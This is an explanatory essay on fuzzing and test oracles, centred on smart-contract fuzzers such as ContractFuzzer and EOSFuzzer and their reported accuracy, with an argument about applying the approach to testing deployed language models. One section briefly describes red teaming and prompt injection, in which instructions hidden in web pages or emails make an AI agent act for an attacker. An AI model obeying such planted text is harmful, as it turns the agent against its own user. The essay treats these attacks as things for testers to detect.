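# Smart-Contract Fuzzing as a Model for Testing Deployed Language Models

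## Fuzzing, test oracles and deployed language models

Fuzzing tests software by automatically running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Researchers have used it since about 1990 to find flaws in ordinary programs, and since 2018 they have applied it widely to smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Some contract fuzzers also stage a known attack against the contract and check fixed conditions, called test oracles, to decide whether the attack worked. Companies that offer language models to the public have a testing problem that appears similar, because anyone can send the model anything, some senders are hostile, and nobody can read every answer. Whether the contract method suits that problem depends largely on what a test oracle is and where it comes from.

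### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing began after a researcher logged in to a workstation from home over a phone line and rain put stray characters on the line, which crashed ordinary utility programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) investigated such crashes experimentally in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a generator of random characters, named it fuzz, and used it to test 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, across seven versions of UNIX.

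Their experiment shows the four steps of the fuzzing loop in a simple form. The fuzzer generates an input, in this case a stream of up to 100,000 random characters, and runs the target program on it. It then observes the result, which here meant using a script to look for the "core" file that UNIX leaves behind when a program terminates abnormally. Finally, it decides whether the program failed. A crash or an endless hang counted as a failure, and anything else counted as a success. The loop then repeats with a new input. Roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities failed on each system.

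Later fuzzers elaborate the steps but keep the order. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the inputs the program expects, so the developer must not have planned for at least some of them. The inputs need not be random. Many fuzzers start from seeds, which are usually well-formed inputs such as a valid image file, and mutate them a little at a time. Others build inputs from a grammar or a model of the format. A fuzzer may also use the results of each run to choose later inputs. If a mutated seed reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. This choice is usually based on coverage, a measure of how much of the target the tests have exercised.

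Fuzzers differ in how much of the target they can observe. A black-box fuzzer, in the survey's sense, observes only the target's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals to work out which inputs would lead down which path, which takes much longer per input. A grey-box fuzzer, between the two, collects some internal information that is quick to gather, typically code coverage, and uses the saved time to run more tests. Manès and colleagues admit that the borders are not always clear, and contract testing makes them less so. Huang, Jiang and Chan (2020), in *EOSFuzzer*, call their tool black-box although it runs contracts on a modified machine that logs the instructions the contracts execute. Across these fields, "black-box" reliably means that the tester generates tests without the target's source code or internal feedback, but the term doesn't specify how much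 the tester may observe when judging the result.

### Crashes and the oracle problem

The last step of the loop needs a procedure that separates a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this a test oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. A machine can produce millions of inputs, but a person or another program still has to determine what the tested program should have done with each.

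For ordinary software, a crash solves the oracle problem with almost no effort, because the operating system already reports when a fatal error ends a program. The tester doesn't need to know what the program is for, since neither a spelling checker nor a compiler should crash, whatever the input. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle because it relies on general knowledge about programs rather than a specification of what this particular system must and must not do. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* notes that a program can pass without responding sensibly to the input, and may even quietly exit. Because the rule is so crude, testers can apply it unchanged across programs, systems and decades. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the exercise some thirty years later and found crashes or hangs in 9 of 74 utilities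 on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS.

However, the rule misses any failure that does not stop the program. Manès and colleagues give the example of a memory error that overwrites a pointer (a stored memory address) with another valid address. The program may then run to the end and deliver a wrong result, and the fuzzer records a pass. Testers catch some of these failures with sanitizers, which are additions to the program that detect unsafe behaviour and force a crash. One of the best known, AddressSanitizer, checks memory accesses and slows a program by 73% on average. But sanitizers only catch behaviour that would be wrong in nearly any program, so payroll software that pays everyone twice would pass all of them. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) likewise states that crash-type oracles need no specification and scale to long campaigns, but can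 miss silent errors of meaning.

When a program fails without crashing, the tester therefore needs another way to detect the failure. If a formal, machine-checkable specification exists, the fuzzer can compare the program's behaviour against it. Otherwise, the tester can sometimes derive an oracle from an earlier version of the program, a second program that does the same job, or a relation that must hold between outputs. For example, a sine function should return the same value for an angle and for 180 degrees minus that angle, which a tester can check without knowing the correct value. If none of these is available, a person must judge the output. People make good oracles because they know informal, unwritten expectations and norms, but their time is expensive. Barr and colleagues add that machine-generated inputs slow the work, since a person must make sense of a strange input before judging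 the response.

Security testers can also write a rule that detects one kind of attack. The survey by Manès and colleagues describes two tools that do this for websites. KameleonFuzz looks for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. It loads the resulting page in a real browser and compares the page's structure with hand-written patterns of a successful attack. μ4SQLi looks for inputs that insert commands into a site's database. The website's response does not reliably reveal such an attack, so the tool monitors the traffic between the site and its database. Both tools use a description of a specific attack and a point where it can be observed, without a description of a correct website. Contract fuzzers work on the same principle.

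Any oracle can make two kinds of error. A false positive flags a failure that is not real, and a false negative misses a real failure. Barr and colleagues define D(a) as true when the oracle accepts a behaviour a, and G(a) as true when the behaviour is acceptable. G is the "ground truth", which nobody has in full outside trivial cases. The oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything acceptable. An unsound oracle produces false negatives, and an incomplete one produces false positives. In general no oracle can be both sound and complete. The crash rule gives a great many false negatives but few false positives, though a program meant to provoke crashes would set it off. Whatever its oracle, a fuzzer can also miss a flaw if it never generates an input that exposes the flaw.

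The same framework allows a probabilistic test oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. If the oracle is reliably better than chance on a given case, a tester can query it repeatedly to reach any desired level of confidence in the verdict. Repetition does not correct an oracle that favors the wrong verdict.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program at a fixed address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine, which gives a certain output for the right money and selection. The guide's sample contract sells cupcakes for one ether (Ethereum's currency) each and rejects buyers who send less. A contract holds its own balance, no user controls it once it is running, and its transactions are irreversible. People and other contracts call it through its application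 binary interface (ABI), a published list of its functions and the type of each argument, such as a whole number, an address or a piece of text. The *Contract ABI Specification* for Solidity, a widely used contract language, defines the exact byte format of a call, in which the first four bytes select the function and the encoded arguments follow. A fuzzer can therefore use the ABI to construct valid calls from the start. Contracts are also hard to change after deployment. Ethereum's *Upgrading smart contracts* explains that developers can put a proxy contract in front and later redirect it to new code, but only if they design the system to allow this.

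Crashes are little help with such programs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, note that most contract vulnerabilities lie in the business logic and do not crash the machine that runs the contract. In June 2016 attackers exploited a bug in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum, and took 3.6 million ether. From the machine's side those were valid transactions. Contract fuzzers therefore bring their own test oracles and match them against a record of what the contract did, an approach that Jiang, Liu and Chan (2018), in *ContractFuzzer*, introduced for Ethereum. (Blockchain developers also use the word "oracle" for a service that supplies contracts with outside data such as prices. Test oracles are unrelated to these.)

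The inputs also differ from those of the UNIX experiment. A contract keeps state from earlier transactions, so a single call may reveal nothing, and a test is a sequence of calls in a workable order. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the flaw is in a function for withdrawing money, and the fuzzer can reach it only after calling another function to make a deposit.

### Deployed language models

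A deployed language model takes in text and produces text for outside users through a chat window or a programming interface. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. Developers train most deployed models to decline certain requests, and such a response is called a refusal. Many providers also run filters, separate programs that screen the user's message or the model's reply and can block either. An outside tester who gets no answer may therefore not know whether the model or a filter was responsible. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by sending messages or running code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo,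 Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a bank that hands loan approvals to an agent. It uses the term trajectory for the step-by-step record of an agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does. People can do this by hand or use programs to do it in bulk. Bulk testing produces more replies than people can read, so testers often pass them to a judge model, which is a second language model or a classifier that labels each reply as acceptable or not. AI agents are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act for the attacker. The user may have done nothing wrong and is often the victim.

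Three steps of the fuzzing loop transfer easily to language models. A program can generate a prompt, send it and store the reply. The fourth step, deciding whether the reply is a failure, is harder because a model that gives a dangerous answer does not crash, and the reply arrives in the same form as any other. Huo and colleagues consider this oracle problem "especially acute" for agents, because correctness is "distributional rather than point-valued". They mean that one query can have many acceptable responses, and that which responses are acceptable may depend on the context and on who is asking. A contract fuzzer can treat a stolen balance as a failure regardless of how the request was worded.

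Smart-contract fuzzing relies on a typed interface that defines valid calls, attacks concrete enough to script, a record of what the target did, and a fixed rule that turns the record into a verdict. Views differ on how much of this applies to language models. One view is that enough carries over to chat models, with generated prompts in place of function calls and a judge model in place of the fixed rule. A narrower view is that the analogy holds only where an ordinary program can check a model's actions, such as whether an agent sent a message or altered a file. The sceptical view is that a language model is the wrong kind of target, because nobody has a formal specification of what it may say and its behaviour varies from run to run.

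## How contract fuzzers stage attacks and decide whether they worked

ContractFuzzer, for Ethereum, and EOSFuzzer, a later tool for EOSIO, use the same method, and Jiang and Chan worked on both. Each tool puts a copy of the contract on a private blockchain and sends it both ordinary calls and scripted attacks. A modified virtual machine (the program that executes contracts) logs what happens, and the tool applies a separate test oracle to the log for each kind of flaw. Both tools need only the compiled bytecode and the ABI, which is useful on EOSIO, where most developers keep their source code private.

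### Generating the calls

Both tools build their calls from the ABI. For fixed-size arguments, such as whole numbers, Jiang and colleagues' ContractFuzzer combines random values from the valid range with values that contracts often use. For variable-length arguments, such as text, it picks a random length and then fills it. It also generates some values just outside what the ABI allows.

Addresses need more care, because the function under test may call the contract at the address it receives. If nothing suitable is there, the call fails and the test reveals little. According to the 2018 paper, ContractFuzzer therefore scans the bytecode for the four-byte identifiers of functions the contract calls elsewhere, finds other contracts on the test network that offer functions with the same identifiers, and passes their addresses as arguments. *GasFuzzer* (Ashraf, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which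 presents a tool built on the released code, describes ContractFuzzer as taking its addresses from a file prepared in advance.

The result of a call can also depend on who makes it. ContractFuzzer calls each function from three kinds of account: the contract's creator, an unrelated outsider, and an attacker contract. Each account makes every call twice, once with ether attached and once without. A function with arguments gets 6*k* calls, where *k* is the number of inputs the fuzzer has generated for it, and a function without arguments gets six. The calls for all the functions go into one pool, and the fuzzer draws from it at random so that the functions run in many different orders. It does not use what it observes in one call to choose the next.

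EOSFuzzer generates numbers in a similar way, choosing the maximum, the minimum or a random value. EOS payments carry a memo, a short text that some contracts compare with a fixed string before they accept the money. A random string would almost never match, so Huang and colleagues extract the constant strings from the bytecode and use those as candidates. When a function expects an account name, EOSFuzzer always supplies the name of the contract under test, because many functions work only on the contract itself.

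### Attacker contracts and the private network

Some flaws appear only when another contract responds in a hostile way, so calls from an ordinary account can't reveal them. To find these flaws, testers write an attacker contract and deploy it alongside the target. The attacker contract carries out an attack scenario, a scripted sequence of steps that reproduces a known kind of attack. ContractFuzzer has one attacker contract, and EOSFuzzer has two, each for a different attack on payments. An EOSFuzzer test case mixes these attacks with ordinary function calls and has a random length.

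The fuzzer varies the calls around an attack, but a person has to know the attack beforehand and write it down. For example, EOSFuzzer does not yet detect a flaw that lets a gambler cancel the whole transaction whenever the bet loses. Huang and colleagues explain that their tool could cover this flaw with little work, but someone would have to write another attacker contract that places the bet, checks its own balance and reverses the transaction if the bet lost. The tools therefore search many contracts for a few known weaknesses and would not discover a new class of attack by themselves.

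Jiang and colleagues run their tests on a private network with a single node. They set the mining difficulty very low so that transactions go through quickly, and they argue that one node is enough because the flaws they study are in the contracts, not the network.

EOSFuzzer also resets its test network after every test case. This slows testing, but Huang and colleagues accept the delay because resetting keeps the log of each test short, which makes debugging easier. Since every test case starts from the same state, a failure cannot be left over from an earlier attack, and a tester can check a report by replaying one short sequence. However, the reset also erases any state that would have built up over a longer series of calls.

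### What the modified machine records

Both teams use instrumentation, which means they modify the machine that runs a program so that it records what the program does. For each call, ContractFuzzer logs the caller, the contract called, the function and its arguments, the amount of ether sent, and the gas available. (Ethereum charges for computation in units of gas. A caller sets an allowance in advance, and execution stops when it runs out.) If the call triggers others, including calls in other contracts, the log keeps the whole chain. ContractFuzzer also records 34 of the 129 kinds of instruction in Ethereum's virtual machine. Jiang and colleagues chose those that their oracles use or that can change a contract's state.

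EOSFuzzer records more than its oracles require. It logs each control-flow, arithmetic or comparison instruction with its inputs and result. Huang and colleagues made the log this broad so that later oracles could use it without further changes to the virtual machine. They also modified the functions that supply block data and the system contract that handles EOS payments, so the log shows when a contract reads block data or a payment is made.

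Ashraf and colleagues class ContractFuzzer as black-box, and Huang and colleagues class EOSFuzzer the same way, because the label concerns only how a tool chooses its inputs. Even in that sense the label is loose, since both tools take hints from the bytecode. The oracle can use every instruction the machine recorded to judge a run. Huang and colleagues write that they could make EOSFuzzer grey-box by having the machine log branch coverage as well. By contrast, outsiders who test a deployed language model usually see only its reply.

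### A worked example: the fake EOS transfer

EOSIO contracts receive EOS through a system contract named eosio.token, which keeps the balances. The payer sends eosio.token an action (a request to run a named function) called transfer. After moving the money, eosio.token notifies the payer and the payee by passing each a copy of the action. If the payee is a contract, the copy starts its *apply* function, the entry point that every EOSIO contract must have, and *apply* selects which of the contract's functions to run. A gambling contract treats a payment received this way as a bet.

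The *apply* function receives three values, which ChainSecurity's *The Dispatcher* (2019) explains in detail. *Receiver* is the account whose code is running at the moment. *Code* is the account to which someone originally sent the action. *Action* is the name of the requested function. When a player makes a real payment to a game, *receiver* is the game, *code* is eosio.token and *action* is transfer. A contract that handles EOS should therefore enforce the rule

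*action* = transfer ⇒ *code* = eosio.token.

The gambling contract EOSBet originally had a weaker rule. Apart from error messages, it let an action through if *code* was either eosio.token or EOSBet itself. It accepted the first because payments arrive through eosio.token, and the second because players call the game's other functions directly. However, the function that registered bets was also named transfer, and players could call it directly too.

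An attacker contract exploits this by sending a transfer action directly to the game, with arguments that describe a payment from the attacker. *Code* is then the game, so the action passes. No money moves because the eosio.token contract is not involved, but the game registers a bet and will pay out if the bet wins. In September 2018 thieves took about 40,000 EOS from EOSBet by calling its transfer function from outside, a loss of $200,000 according to The Next Web's *Hacker exploits EOS smart contract to steal $200K from gambling app* (2018).

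EOSFuzzer stages the attack with an attacker contract named fakeTransferAgent. It makes the direct call and also tries a variant in which it receives a transfer action itself and forwards it to the target. In the variant, *code* names the attacker contract, which is neither the target nor eosio.token. The oracle then applies the rule

CanReceiveEOS ∧ TransferCalled

where ∧ means "and". CanReceiveEOS is true if a real payment through eosio.token sets off the target's transfer function. TransferCalled is true if the fake payment sets it off too.

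EOSFuzzer evaluates both conditions by counting how often the instruction CallIndirect appears in the log. The virtual machine executes this instruction whenever *apply* hands an action to one of a contract's functions. A real payment produces one CallIndirect in eosio.token and a second in the target if the target responds. The fake payment produces one in the attacker contract and a second in the target if the target accepts it. EOSFuzzer treats each condition as true if it counts at least two. It can attribute the second CallIndirect to the transfer function because the tester controls the scenario and the attacker contract requests nothing else.

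The first condition prevents false alarms about contracts that don't handle EOS payments. Some contracts manage their own currency and have a transfer function that anyone may call directly. The fake payment would reach that function, but the real payment has no effect on such a contract, so CanReceiveEOS is false and EOSFuzzer reports nothing.

The repair is a single assertion in *apply* that stops a transfer action unless *code* is eosio.token. In a repaired contract, the attack ends at the assertion, so the second CallIndirect never appears and TransferCalled is false. With EOSIO's later development tools, a developer can simply mark a function to respond only to transfers from eosio.token, as EOSIO's *Generator Attributes* shows.

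The oracle doesn't check whether the game registered a bet or lost money. It infers the danger from the fact that a function ran.

### The reentrancy oracle

ContractFuzzer's oracle for reentrancy, the flaw behind the DAO theft, requires more direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a contract named BountyHunt, which records the bounty it owes each account. Its function claimBounty looks up the amount, sends the ether, and only then sets the record to zero. On Ethereum, a plain payment to a contract starts that contract's fallback function. An attacker's contract claims a bounty, and when the ether arrives, its fallback function claims the bounty again. BountyHunt has not yet cleared the record, so it pays a second time. The cycle can continue until BountyHunt has no ether left.

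The oracle for this attack is

ReentrancyCall ∧ CallAgentWithValue.

ReentrancyCall is true if a function call appears more than once in the chain of calls that it started. This alone would not prove a theft, since a function may call itself harmlessly, so CallAgentWithValue adds three requirements. The target must have sent some ether. The recipient must have received enough gas to run further code, which rules out send and transfer, Ethereum's two restricted ways of paying. The recipient must also be the tester's attacker contract, not an account specified by the target.

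ContractFuzzer reports reentrancy only when its own attack has succeeded on the test network, so each report comes with a demonstration. The four-part condition also filters out contracts that merely look vulnerable. For example, a contract that pays only one fixed address may send the money before it updates its records, but a stranger can't profit from that.

### Oracles with less direct evidence

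Fixing the fake transfer flaw leaves a related one open. As ChainSecurity points out, checking *code* confirms only that eosio.token handled some transfer, so the contract must also check who received the money. In a forged transfer notification, an attacker sends real EOS through eosio.token from one of their accounts to another. Eosio.token notifies the second account, which holds a contract that forwards the notification to the game. *Code* is still eosio.token, so a game that doesn't check the recipient credits the attacker with a payment the game never received. EOSBet also lost at least $338,000 this way in October 2018, a month after the first theft, according to The Next Web's *Hackers target EOS gambling dApp once again, $338K believed stolen* (2018).

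EOSFuzzer's oracle for this flaw is TransferCalled ∧ ¬CheckRecipient, where ¬ means "not". Because three contracts now take part, TransferCalled requires at least three CallIndirect instructions. To evaluate CheckRecipient, EOSFuzzer searches the log from the third CallIndirect onward for an instruction that compares the attacker contract's name with the target's. Such a comparison indicates that the target checked who received the money.

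This oracle detects the absence of a comparison, so its accuracy depends on the amount of testing. A contract may make the comparison on a path that the fuzzer has not yet reached. EOSFuzzer therefore repeats the attack many times and reports the contract only if the comparison never appears. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a short run can produce false positives and expect them to become rare as the number of attacks grows. False negatives are also possible in principle, since a contract that made the comparison and ignored the result would pass.

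Block information dependency affects contracts that need random numbers. Blockchains have no good source of randomness, so some gambling contracts calculate the winning number from data about recent blocks. The game EOSDice combined such data with its own balance, the time and a few other values. A player could work out all of these before betting, and attackers did so and won 2,545 EOS. The oracle, BlockInfoRead ∧ EOSTransferCalled, reports a contract that reads block data and also causes a transfer of EOS. It needs no attacker contract.

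ContractFuzzer has two oracles of the same form, for contracts that rely on a block's timestamp or number. On Ethereum, the miner who produces a block can shift its timestamp within a window of up to 900 seconds, and can use this to win a game that depends on the time. All three oracles show only that two events occurred in the same run, not that the first influenced the second. To show influence, the tool would have to follow each value through the computation, and Jiang and colleagues decided that the overhead was too high for the few errors this would prevent.

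### ContractFuzzer's results

Jiang and colleagues collected contracts with public source code so that they could check ContractFuzzer's reports by hand. They managed to deploy 6,991 of these contracts and ran the fuzzer on a desktop computer for about 80 hours, until the results began to level off. It produced 459 reports in seven classes. In the table, ∨ means "or".

| Flaw | What the oracle looks for | Reports | True positives |
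|---|---|---|---|
| Gasless send | A payment by send fails because the recipient runs out of gas | 138 | 100% |
| Exception disorder | A nested call fails, but the outermost call signals no failure | 36 | 100% |
| Reentrancy | ReentrancyCall ∧ CallAgentWithValue | 14 | 100% |
| Timestamp dependency | TimestampOp ∧ (SendCall ∨ EtherTransfer) | 152 | 96.05% |
| Block number dependency | BlockNumOp ∧ (SendCall ∨ EtherTransfer) | 82 | 96.34% |
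| Dangerous delegatecall | A caller's input selects which outside function runs with access to the contract's own storage | 7 | 100% |
| Freezing ether | The contract holds ether but has no code of its own to send it out | 30 | 100% |

The reports include the DAO contract and the Parity wallet, whose delegatecall flaw had cost its users about $30 million. Jiang and colleagues count nine false positives, six for timestamps and three for block numbers. In all nine, the contract read the timestamp or block number and transferred ether, but the value it read did not affect the transfer.

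The rates of 100% partly reflect how the authors define the flaws. For gasless send, they argue that false positives are impossible because the oracle checks for the exact error code in the virtual machine. That code proves that a payment failed, but the danger they describe arises only if the sender then mishandles the failure, which the oracle does not test for. A contract that noticed the failed payment and kept the money available for the recipient would still count as a true positive.

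Missed flaws are harder to count, because someone has to find them by other means. Jiang and colleagues ran a second tool, Oyente, on the same contracts. Oyente uses symbolic execution, which reasons about the possible paths through a program without running it on particular inputs. Both tools detect reentrancy and one other class of flaw. ContractFuzzer reported 14 cases of reentrancy, all correctly, and missed one. Oyente missed none, but 28 of its 43 reports were false. The code of those 28 contracts suggested an attack, but the attack would have failed because some contracts sent too little gas for a second call, some let only their owner call the function, and the rest paid only a fixed address.

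For timestamp dependency, ContractFuzzer missed 95 cases, or about two in five. Oyente made 273 reports, 70 of them false, and missed 44 cases. Many of ContractFuzzer's misses occurred because it ran the contract at one particular moment. For example, a contract named BDSM_Crowdsale returned any payment that arrived before 20 December 2017. The experiment took place after that date, so the contract never returned any ether and the oracle had no transfer to observe. In other cases, the functions had to run in a specific order that the fuzzer did not find in the time available. The paper gives no count of missed flaws for the five classes that Oyente does not cover.

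### EOSFuzzer's results

Huang and colleagues tested 3,963 contracts, 82 with source code and 3,881 without. Each contract received around 1,000 calls and attacks over about 90 seconds. The researchers read the source code of the 82 contracts to find the errors. They also compared EOSFuzzer with EVulHunter, a tool that analyses bytecode without running it and does not cover block information dependency.

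| Flaw | EOSFuzzer: reports | False positives | Missed | EVulHunter: reports | False positives | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block information dependency | 2 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Forged transfer notification | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Fake EOS transfer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

EVulHunter produced no output for eight of the 82 contracts, and 18 of its 21 reports were false. One cause of the false reports was that it recognised a check on the recipient written as an if-statement but missed the same check written as an assertion. EOSFuzzer avoids this kind of error because it observes the comparison as the machine performs it, however the developer wrote it.

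The comparison clearly favors EOSFuzzer, but the numbers are small. By the authors' count, the 82 contracts contain eight real flaws of the three kinds, and EOSFuzzer found seven. One more miss or false report would have changed its error rates considerably.

The flaw EOSFuzzer missed is in lottery10, a lottery contract that depends on block data. The contract accepts only payments of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000, 1,000,000 or 10,000,000, and only the tenth accepted payment makes the bet that exposes the flaw. EOSFuzzer chooses amounts at random, so it rarely hits an accepted figure once, let alone ten times. The reset also restarts the contract's count with every test case, so all ten payments would have to fall within one. The method relies on a thousand or so random calls, in short sequences from a fresh start, to reach the dangerous code. When they don't, the oracle has nothing to check and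 the contract passes. Huang and colleagues suggest running a much larger campaign or using feedback from earlier runs.

The false positive, a contract named vigor, occurred because the oracle is built on the assumption that the function that responds to a real payment is the one named transfer. Vigor has a transfer function that anyone can call directly, but a different function, assetin, handles incoming EOS. When EOSFuzzer sends a real payment, assetin runs and produces the second CallIndirect, so CanReceiveEOS is true. When the attacker contract makes its fake payment, transfer runs and also produces a second CallIndirect, so TransferCalled is true, even though the fake payment never reached the code that handles money. The oracle only counts instructions, so it cannot detect that two different functions ran.

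Huang and colleagues consider vigor's design unusual, and it was the only such case among the 82 contracts. In *AntFuzzer*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2022) later traced 147 false reports from EOSFuzzer to the same cause in a larger collection. They avoided these false reports by comparing the addresses of the two functions.

In the 3,881 contracts without source code, EOSFuzzer reported 265 fake EOS transfers, 183 forged transfer notifications and 3 block information dependencies. These 451 reports are candidate findings, which are failures that an automatic oracle has flagged but nobody has yet confirmed. A candidate becomes a confirmed finding when human review or a working demonstration verifies it. Huang and colleagues say they could not easily review these contracts by hand, and offer the figures as an estimate of how common the flaws are.

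They did produce a demonstration for one of the contracts, a lottery named diamond1. They gave it 1,000 EOS on the test network and added a check that compared the contract's balance before and after each call. The run took seven calls. EOSFuzzer first sent a real payment to see whether the contract responded, then sent three forged notifications, each of which the contract accepted as a bet. A fake EOS transfer failed, and a call to the deposit function changed nothing. The last call ended the lottery, and diamond1, which had received no stake for the bet, paid the attacker's account 26.46 EOS. Its balance fell to 973.54 EOS.

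## How reliable the contract oracles proved

Jiang and colleagues judged nearly all of ContractFuzzer's reports correct, but they were checking their own tool against their own definitions of each flaw. ContractFuzzer did much worse both when other researchers later ran it on contracts with known flaws and when they re-examined many of its original reports.

### An independent comparison

Wu and colleagues collected 2,000 Ethereum contracts from earlier research datasets and public repositories and used them to compare 11 fuzzers. They gave each fuzzer 30 minutes per contract, ran the experiment 20 times, and averaged the results.

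Such a comparison needs correct labels, and some labels in the older datasets were wrong. Three volunteers therefore re-inspected a contract if at least two fuzzers reported a flaw other than the labelled one, or if no fuzzer found the labelled flaw. However, if only one fuzzer found a real but unlabelled flaw, the contract could keep its old label, and the correct report would then count as false.

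Three of the fuzzers have no oracles for specific flaws, so the detection results cover the other eight. The table shows the six classes of flaw that ContractFuzzer can report. The last two columns are for the fuzzer with the most true reports in each class.

| Flaw | Contracts with the flaw | ContractFuzzer: true reports | False reports | Best fuzzer: true reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
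| Reentrancy | 121 | 6 | 11 | 54 | 11 |
| Block information dependency | 317 | 39 | 28 | 223 | 32 |
| Unhandled exception | 188 | 14 | 10 | 76 | 23 |
| Gasless send | 122 | 17 | 5 | 55 | 247 |
| Freezing ether | 80 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| Dangerous delegatecall | 29 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 2 |

Across the six classes, ContractFuzzer found about one flaw in nine, and about two in five of its reports were false. Newer fuzzers found many more flaws, but the best missed more than half of the reentrancy cases.

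Wu and colleagues name faulty oracles as the main cause of false reports. Some rules are too broad. Two fuzzers report reentrancy whenever a contract calls another contract and then writes to storage, even if the two steps are unrelated. Other rules are too narrow and miss variants of the flaw. The fuzzers also have no information about a contract's purpose. Several can report an "ether leak", meaning that any user can take ether out of the contract, and may report one in a lottery, which is designed to pay strangers.

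### Why ContractFuzzer's results differ

Jiang and colleagues judged all 14 of ContractFuzzer's reentrancy reports correct and knew of one case it had missed. In the later comparison, the tool made 6 correct reports and 11 false ones, and missed 115 cases.

ContractFuzzer's misses are easier to explain. The original count was a minimum because it came from a comparison with only one other tool. ContractFuzzer is slow because it simulates a whole blockchain network, including mining new blocks. Wu and colleagues measured 0.09 transactions per second, or about 160 in half an hour. It does not use feedback, and it was one of the two fuzzers that covered the least code. Some contracts would not run on some of the fuzzers because the tools depended on outdated software, but Wu and colleagues do not report how many of ContractFuzzer's misses this explains.

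The false reports come partly from a difference in definition. Jiang and colleagues counted a report as correct if the attacker contract re-entered a function and received ether. Wu and colleagues also require that the contract update its records too late, so that the second call uses outdated information, and they fault ContractFuzzer's oracle for not checking for this.

The released tool may also differ from the published design. According to Wu and colleagues, ContractFuzzer does not check whether a caller controls the inputs of a delegatecall, but the 2018 paper describes an oracle that checks this, and neither paper resolves the contradiction.

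Developers have continued to refine oracles for individual classes of flaw. *SAEFUZZ* (Yu, Wei and Li, 2026) presents a fuzzer with five such oracles. Its reentrancy oracle requires the contract to read a storage location before the outgoing call and write to the same location afterwards. ContractFuzzer did not use this kind of evidence. The block-data oracle requires the data to influence the payment, a check that Jiang and colleagues had considered too demanding.

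In a test on 200 contracts, 11 of them vulnerable, SAEFUZZ found nine of the flaws and made one false report. The older fuzzer sFuzz also found nine but made 11 false reports. Without its dedicated oracles, SAEFUZZ found seven flaws and made 29 false reports. Eleven flaws are too few for a firm conclusion, and Yu and colleagues list further gaps in their evaluation, including missing details about time limits and the versions of the competing tools. They also describe their oracles as heuristic.

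### A general oracle based on bookkeeping

A different approach is to look for the damage that many attacks have in common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) observe in *Oracle-Supported Dynamic Exploit Generation for Smart Contracts* that contracts that manage shared money usually record how much each participant owns. A successful theft tends to leave this record inconsistent with the actual money. Their tool, ContraMaster, checks for this mismatch using two invariants, conditions that should hold for every valid transaction.

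The first is the balance invariant. Let *m*(*a*) be the amount that the contract records for account *a*, and *bal* the money that the contract holds. Then

Σ *m*(*a*) − *bal* = *K*,

where the sum runs over all participants and *K* is a constant. If someone deposits 5 ether, both the sum and the balance should rise by 5, so the difference stays the same.

Suppose an attacker deposits 5 ether in a contract with the reentrancy flaw and withdraws 3. During the payment, the attacker's contract calls the withdrawal function again for another 3. The recorded balance is still 5, so the contract pays again. It then subtracts 3 from the record twice. The result should be −1, but the record can't hold a negative number, so it wraps around to a very large positive one. The sum of the recorded balances no longer matches the ether the contract holds, and ContraMaster reports a violation.

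If the attacker had deposited 10 ether, the same two withdrawals would have left a correct record of 4, and the invariant would have held. ContractFuzzer would report both runs. ContraMaster avoids reporting the harmless one, but it can detect the flaw only after finding amounts that cause damage.

The second condition, the transaction invariant, applies when a contract pays an account *r*:

Δ*m*(*r*) + Δ*bal*(*r*) = 0,

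where Δ means the change during the transaction and *bal*(*r*) is the recipient's own money. Whatever the contract deducts from the recipient's record must arrive in the recipient's account. If a payment fails and the contract deducts it anyway, the sum is not zero.

To apply these rules, ContraMaster must work out which variable holds the record. It sends payments of various sizes to the contract and looks for a variable that rises by the same amounts. This worked for 185 of the 218 contracts in the experiment. ContraMaster also uses feedback from earlier runs to choose its next sequence of transactions, and for each violation it produces a script that repeats the attack.

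Wang and colleagues examined 218 contracts that earlier tools had reported as vulnerable and found that only 28 were exploitable, which means 87.16% were not. ContractFuzzer had reported 188 of the 218, and the researchers drew the other 30 at random from contracts that Zeus, a verification tool, had flagged for arithmetic errors. The exploitable contracts were 6 of the 14 that ContractFuzzer reported for reentrancy, 13 of the 36 for exception disorder, 6 of the 138 for gasless send, and 3 of the 30 from Zeus.

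The gasless sends account for most of the headline figure. ContractFuzzer had counted payments made with the transfer command, which automatically undoes the whole transaction if the recipient runs out of gas. Without this class, 22 of 80 reports, or a little over a quarter, were exploitable. Many of the exception disorder reports had a similar weakness. For example, a contract named Store correctly handles a failed payment by restoring the customer's record, but ContractFuzzer reported it because the contract did not stop with an error.

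The reentrancy report on the contract FunFairSale is harder to understand. Only the owner can withdraw from FunFairSale, and a withdrawal pays out everything at once, so a second one fails for lack of funds. Under the published oracle, ContractFuzzer should report a contract only if the money goes to the tester's attacker contract, which could happen here only if the attacker contract were the owner. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the report arose.

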